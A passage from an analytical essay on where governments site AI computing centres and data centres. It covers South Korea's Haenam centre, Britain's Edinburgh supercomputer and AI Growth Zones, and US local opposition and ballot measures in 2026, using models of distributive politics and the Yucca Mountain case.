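China's experience also makes it harder to blame overbuilding on legislatures, because its local governments built too much without trading votes and against the central government's published plan. Beijing could choose good locations for its hubs, but it could not easily stop local governments elsewhere from building as long as their officials gained from construction and somebody else paid for the idle chips.

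### How South Korea's centre came to Haenam

South Korea wanted one national AI computing centre outside the crowded area around Seoul. The government invited companies to join it in building and running the centre, but none bid in May 2025 or in a second round that June.

Companies disliked the terms. The government wanted to own 51 per cent of the venture while private partners supplied much of the money and expertise. It could also require them to buy back its shares, and it wanted the centre to use a growing proportion of Korean-made AI chips. In September it cut the public stake to less than 30 per cent and dropped the buyback and chip conditions.

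A consortium led by Samsung SDS, the technology services arm of the Samsung group, then submitted the only bid. In October it proposed a site at Solaseado, a planned coastal development in Haenam, South Jeolla province. The project was expected to cost about 2.5 trillion won and have 50,000 advanced chips by 2030. Solaseado's plentiful land and solar power are good reasons to build there.

The nearby city of Gwangju was furious. It already had a public AI data centre and a cluster of AI companies, and it had campaigned for the national centre for months. City leaders said that President Lee Jae-myung had promised during his election campaign to put the centre there.

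If President Lee had chosen the site to keep a promise, Gwangju should have won. Party politics can't explain why it lost to Haenam, because both places vote overwhelmingly for Lee's party. The simplest explanation is that the consortium, which would supply most of the money, preferred the cheaper and larger site. The government received only one bid, so it had little power to insist on a different place, and outsiders have no rival proposal to compare with the winner.

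The failed tenders were a useful check, because a government that pays for everything can go ahead with a project that no company would back. The South Korean government had to change its terms before anyone would invest, and private investors can likewise refuse to build a European gigafactory. But companies may also refuse a project with large public benefits, so their lack of interest doesn't prove that a centre isn't needed.

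### Edinburgh's supercomputer and Britain's growth zones

In October 2023 Britain's Conservative government chose the University of Edinburgh to host a supercomputer costing about £800 million. The university already ran the national supercomputer for scientific research and had spent £31 million on a building for the new one. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 cancelled the project within a month, saying its predecessor had never set aside the money. In June 2025 it restored the project with up to £750 million.

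Patronage doesn't explain the cancellation. Labour had just won four of Edinburgh's five parliamentary seats, and Ian Murray, the cabinet minister for Scotland, represented one of them, so local influence should have protected the project.

The restoration is harder to interpret. It came 11 months before an election to the Scottish Parliament, so ministers stood to gain from it. But they announced it in a government-wide spending review, after the Treasury had changed its borrowing rules to allow more investment. Scientists had also argued throughout that Britain was falling behind other countries. Both parties chose the same site, which suggests that Edinburgh's experience and its finished building mattered more than who was in power.

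The case also shows how easily a government can cancel a machine before it has bought the chips. In 2024, few construction workers or contractors had a reason to defend the supercomputer, and little of the total money had been spent, so it was much easier to stop than the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway.

In January 2025 the British government announced AI Growth Zones, where developers of private data centres get help with planning permission and electricity connections. It named Culham in Oxfordshire, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority has its headquarters, as the first zone before opening a competition for the others. Applicants had to show that their site could have at least 500 MW of power by 2030, and that they had suitable land and a credible plan to develop it.

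A minimum this high limits how far a government can spread the zones, because many places can't get that much power. It also favours old industrial areas with strong grid connections, where politicians often want new jobs anyway. After Culham, the government named zones in north-east England, north Wales, south Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland.

In July 2025, before announcing the winning sites, ministers said that Scotland and Wales would get zones. That looks like universalism among the nations of Britain. The Welsh and Scottish zones also came within six months of the May 2026 elections to both countries' parliaments. But the sites had real advantages. Scotland often produces more wind power than its lines can carry south, so a large electricity user there can reduce waste.

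The government later reflected this advantage in its prices, planning to discount electricity by up to £24 per megawatt-hour for data centres in Scottish zones, compared with £14 in north-east England. This is a better way to steer developers than reserving a zone for each nation, because the discount depends on how much a site helps the grid and companies can still build elsewhere if they don't think Scotland is worth it.

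### Who decides, who pays and what the public can see

| Programme | Who decides where | Who pays | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Bidders propose sites and EuroHPC JU's board chooses | Mostly investors; the EU and host countries buy computing time | Scoring formula and national pledges, but not the bids |
| China's data centres | Beijing names hubs, but local governments also build elsewhere | Local governments, state firms and private investors | The national plan, but few reliable figures on use |
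| South Korea's centre | The bidder proposes a site and the government approves it | Mostly the consortium, with a minority public stake | The terms and the winner |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | Ministers | The national government | The budget, but no scored comparison of sites |
| British growth zones | Ministers choose among applicants | Mostly private developers, with public help on power and planning | The criteria and the winners, but no ranking |

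Private investment seems to be a stronger check on size than on location. Investors in Europe and South Korea can refuse to build a centre that they expect to stand empty, while Chinese local governments often built such centres anyway. But a company may willingly build in a politically convenient country or region if the site is good enough and the support is generous.

How much governments disclosed about their choices doesn't follow the same pattern. The EU published detailed scoring rules because it ran a formal competition among countries that don't fully trust one another. British ministers had less need to reassure rival governments and released less about how they chose. The first real test of the EU's rules will come in early 2027, when the board decides whether to follow the experts' ranking.

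## Does local opposition turn AI compute from a prize into a burden?

Distributive politics assumes that places want the projects governments hand out. Gwangju wanted South Korea's national AI centre and was furious to lose it, but by late 2026 many American towns were voting to keep data centres out. If voters see a data centre as a burden, a politician can't reward them by putting one nearby.

### How widespread is the opposition?

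In May 2026 Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) reports that fewer people objected to a nuclear power plant.

Voters are more likely to oppose data centres closer to home. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters in which 40 per cent opposed data centres in the United States, 52 per cent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 per cent opposed them in their own town.

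By Lundry's count, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about data centres on 3 November, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, counts fewer measures but finds the same exception, Harwood, North Dakota. Voters there rejected a review requirement for large industrial projects, and the ballot wording did not mention data centres.

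The towns that held votes were not typical, because places without organised opponents were less likely to hold one. In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, residents forced a vote by collecting signatures against the rezoning of about 546 acres. The opinion polls are therefore a better guide to views in the average town.

Some officials have lost their seats after backing a data centre. In April 2026 voters in Festus, Missouri, voted out every council member up for re-election, a week after the council approved plans for a $6 billion project, according to KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026). The mayor had already signed the contract, and he told KMOX the project would go ahead.

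Voters in Independence, Missouri, also removed council members who had given tax breaks to a data centre, KCUR reports. But many of the unions that supported the data centre endorsed a mayoral candidate who had criticised the deal, according to Government Technology. He said the city should have got better terms, so some of his supporters may have objected to the terms rather than to the data centre itself.

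Governors have moved in the same direction. Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year ban on large data centres in New York (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*), citing their use of energy and water (The Regulatory Review, *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*). Yet she had earlier championed the Empire AI supercomputer in Buffalo. Apparently, a governor can still gain politically from a modest supercomputer for universities when huge commercial data centres have become a liability.

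### Did data centres decide the midterms?

Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points.

How much voters appeared to care depended on how pollsters asked. The table uses figures from Lundry and from Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

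| Survey | What voters said about AI or data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | A crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | A crucial factor | About 25% |
| TrueDot | The most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal | What drove their vote | 1% |

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relies on the kind of question in the first row, but people tend to say that something mattered if a pollster asks how much it mattered. TrueDot tested this by randomly splitting its sample. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 per cent said they had. OpenAI paid for the survey, but that can't easily explain a gap between two halves of the same sample.

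Newsweek argues that incumbents lost their seats because they supported AI, noting that it had rated 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as AI "boosters". But Republicans lost all over the country, and they generally favoured data centres more than Democrats did. A better test would compare boosters with other Republicans in equally competitive seats. Newsweek's Senate evidence is weaker still, since only two of the five defeated Republicans had booster scores, which is 40 per cent, not the 60 per cent it reports.

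The evidence best supports Hashim's (2026) conclusion, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Lundry adds that the election was mainly about the cost of living, and that a data centre was one cause of higher bills that people could vote against.

Politicians may avoid data centres even if the issue decides few national races. In Wisconsin, David Crowley, a candidate for governor, opposed a moratorium but then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent. ABC News counted 34 winning candidates for governor, 12 of whom backed bans or moratoriums. Members of local councils, which often control zoning, face the greatest electoral risk because a single project can dominate a council election.

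### What does a host community gain and lose?

The average data centre in Virginia needs about 50 permanent staff, according to Axios, although up to 1,500 people may work on site during the 12 to 18 months of construction. Tax revenue can matter more than the jobs. A typical large project now costs more than $2 billion, so a property tax of 1 per cent would raise over $20 million in the first year, or about $400,000 for each permanent job. The revenue would fall as the chips lost value, and 38 states offer tax incentives that may reduce it further.

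Landowners can profit greatly. Amazon paid $700 million for 188 acres in Northern Virginia that a homebuilder had assembled for $51 million. Building unions also benefit, and Levy reports that their members often defend projects at council meetings.

The most common complaint is about electricity bills. Tran reports that the independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, attributed $9.3 billion in higher costs in one year to demand from data centres. That is roughly $350 per household in the region, though businesses pay part of it. Some analysts blame PJM's own forecasts for much of the increase.

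Water is a smaller problem nationally than many people think. In 2023 American data centres used less than 1 per cent as much water as the country's farms used for irrigation. But a single large site can still strain a local supply. In Newton County, Georgia, residents near a Meta data centre said their wells ran dry or became contaminated soon after construction began. Neighbours also live with noise from cooling equipment and generators, and rents can rise when construction workers arrive.

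Secrecy makes local opposition worse. Officials in Hermantown, Minnesota, discussed a Microsoft data centre for more than a year before residents found out. In TrueDot's survey, more people said their vote had been affected by politicians not listening than by the data centres themselves.

The gains and losses therefore fall on different people. A county may collect the tax while one neighbourhood hears the generators and the whole grid region pays for new power lines. This allows a different kind of patronage, in which a politician uses a site to reward a developer, a landowner or a union even though most local voters dislike it.

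### When voters notice the nuisance more than the cost

In *The Political Economy of Transportation Investment*, Glaeser and Ponzetto (2017) explain how the same political system can build too many roads in one period and too few in another. In their model, politicians care only about winning elections, and they respond to the voters who notice their proposals. People who will use a road or live beside it are more likely to notice the plan than taxpayers on the other side of the country.

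When a project causes no nuisance, the model gives a version of the law of 1/n. Suppose the national government pays for a road in a region with a tenth of the country's income. Politicians build too much because they count each dollar of spending as only 10 cents if nobody outside the region notices, or 55 cents if outsiders are half as likely to notice as local people.

Nuisance has the opposite effect. Suppose each extra dollar spent on a road also causes 80 cents of harm to its neighbours, making the true cost $1.80. Half the road's users notice the plan, as do a quarter of taxpayers and a tenth of the neighbours. A politician who counts only the effects on people who notice will count 25 cents of tax and 8 cents of nuisance, or 33 cents in total. Since the politician also counts half of the users' benefits, another dollar seems worth spending even if it brings users just 66 cents of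 benefits.

If the neighbours organise and all of them notice the nuisance, the politician counts the full 80 cents of it. That raises the total to $1.05, and the politician wants $2.10 of benefits before spending another dollar. The politician therefore no longer builds roads that would return $2 for every $1.80 of true cost. The politician almost ignored the harm before and now gives it too much weight, although the harm itself is the same.

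Glaeser and Ponzetto use this to explain a pattern that Alan Altshuler and David Luberoff describe in their history of large American projects. Until the early 1960s, cities built highways with federal money and paid little attention to the people in the way. Residents then learned to organise, as Jane Jacobs did against a planned expressway across Lower Manhattan, and they stopped many projects. Later builders spent heavily to avoid disturbing anyone, most famously on Boston's Big Dig, which put a highway underground.

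The model also predicts more building in places that are thinly populated or where people have less education, because opponents there are fewer or less organised. Spending patterns within states support the prediction about density. The evidence on education is weaker because, although less educated people are more likely to live near highways, some of them moved there after the highway opened, when housing nearby was cheap. Some of the decline in road building may have been sensible, since the model assumes that people value their time and comfort more as they get richer.

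Applying the model to AI compute is an inference, but it suggests that opposition could be even stronger than it was to roads. Many of a road's users live nearby and will defend it, whereas a data centre's users live all over the world and rarely know which one they depend on. Mills reports that when Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told focus groups that data centres support services such as GPS and Netflix, participants replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more should be built.

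### How Nevada got the nuclear waste, and then blocked it

In the ten-district example, a single facility lost by nine votes to one because only its host gained. The vote reverses if every district benefits but none wants to host the facility. Suppose it is worth $10 million to each district and does $40 million of harm to its host. The country gains $60 million overall, while the host loses $30 million. The facility wins by nine votes to one, and each district mainly wants to avoid being the host.

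Congress faced this problem with used nuclear fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. A 1982 law told the Energy Department to compare several places for an underground storage site. By 1986 the department had narrowed the list to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, Deaf Smith County in Texas, and Hanford in Washington state. In December 1987 Congress ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain.

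The Speaker of the House, Jim Wright, came from Texas, and the majority leader, Tom Foley, came from Washington. Nevada had two representatives and two first-term senators. Nevadans called the law the "Screw Nevada bill". Texas was one of 25 states competing that year for the Superconducting Super Collider, even as it tried to avoid the nuclear waste site.

Political weakness only partly explains the choice of Yucca Mountain. The site is dry, remote and next to where the government tested nuclear weapons, and the Department of Energy ranked it first of five sites in 1986. Hanford ranked last but still became a finalist. But Congress chose Yucca Mountain before the department had studied any of the three finalists in detail, and dropping the other two meant nobody would find out whether either was better.

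Nevada fought the project for more than 20 years. Its governor vetoed the site in 2002, as the law allowed, but Congress overrode him. The state also refused water permits and went to court, where in 2004 it helped overturn the government's radiation standard because it covered only 10,000 years.

Nevada's position improved as it gained political power. Harry Reid, one of the state's two first-term senators in 1987, became Senate majority leader in 2007. Nevada had also become contested in presidential elections, and Barack Obama promised during his 2008 campaign to stop the project. His administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Congress soon ended the funding. The government had spent about $15 billion, and the mountain still holds no waste.

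A community with little political power can gain more before a slow project is finished. Opponents of data centres have much less time, because a developer can often build one within two years. Voters in Festus replaced half their council, but a data centre contract had already been signed.

### Places that compete and payments that buy consent

Many governments still want data centres. The commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously in spring 2026 to advance a 40,000-acre project despite local protests. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, warned against a national ban, arguing that some parts of the country want development. The Regulatory Review reports that Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a moratorium only because it made no exception for an already approved project.

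Payments can also make an unwanted facility acceptable to its host. In the example above, the other nine districts could each pay the host $4 million. The host would receive $36 million to cover its $30 million loss, and each of the ten districts would end up $6 million ahead.

Compensation rarely overcomes local opposition this easily. The 1987 law offered Nevada $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if the state gave up its right to object, but Nevada refused. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported in 1997 that just over half the people they surveyed in a Swiss community would accept a nuclear waste store, but support fell to about a quarter when compensation was offered. Some people who had seen acceptance as a civic duty may have seen the money as a bribe, or as a sign that the risk was greater than they had thought.

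The right to refuse a project may matter as much as the money. Two Swedish municipalities that already had nuclear plants competed to host the country's nuclear waste store, although either could have said no. Most people also fear a data centre less than nuclear waste, and a company can offer to address residents' complaints directly, for example by paying for new power lines or using less water.

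Companies have begun trying to win over the communities that host their data centres. Microsoft has pledged to stop accepting local tax breaks and to pay for energy upgrades, while Meta promotes the infrastructure spending and large teacher bonuses around its site in Louisiana. OpenAI published new commitments to host communities two days after the midterms. For years, states offered companies tax breaks to attract data centres. If companies now have to pay for permission to build, many places must no longer see the projects as prizes.

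### Prize or burden?

If data centres are a burden, we would expect them to go where resistance is weakest or where nobody needs local consent. West Virginia has banned its counties and towns from limiting data centres. Military land, such as the bases that the Army and Air Force have offered, also avoids much of the need for local consent, because local zoning boards usually have little power over federal property. A state can still hold up a power contract or a water permit. Moratoriums elsewhere would make such land more attractive. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned after the midterms that moratoriums could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American capacity.

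| Evidence | If a site is a prize | If a site is a burden |
|---|---|---|
| Local legislators | Ask for it and claim credit | Oppose it or keep quiet |
| Payments | Places offer companies tax breaks | Companies or governments pay places |
| Timing | Announcements come before elections | Announcements come after elections |
| Location | Contested or loyal districts | Places that are poorly organised or can't refuse |

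Mapping data centres by party can't show whether they are a prize or a burden. Both theories predict sites in rural Republican areas, either because a Republican administration is rewarding its supporters or because few people live close enough to object. The behaviour of local politicians is more informative. Andy Barr claimed credit for the Paducah project four months before an election, which suggests he thought Kentucky voters would welcome it. The Army, by contrast, offered land at nine bases a few weeks after the midterms, when an unpopular announcement would lose the fewest votes, though the date may simply reflect the Army's own schedule.

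Researchers could compare counties on either side of West Virginia's border before and after its law took effect. If projects moved into the state without any change in taxes or power supply, weaker local control would be the likely reason. Researchers could also check whether federal agencies turned to more isolated sites as opposition grew in 2026, after allowing for land, power and water.

Governments can have practical as well as political reasons to avoid opposition. Local resistance blocked or delayed data centres worth an estimated $156 billion in 2025, and delay is so expensive that even a planner who cared only about speed would look for a site where few people would object. It matters more whether the choice of site reduces the harm or only the complaints. Building miles from the nearest house reduces both, while building beside a poor town that lacks the money or the legal power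 to fight the project reduces only the complaints. Putting a data centre on a military site doesn't contain its noise or protect the local water supply either.
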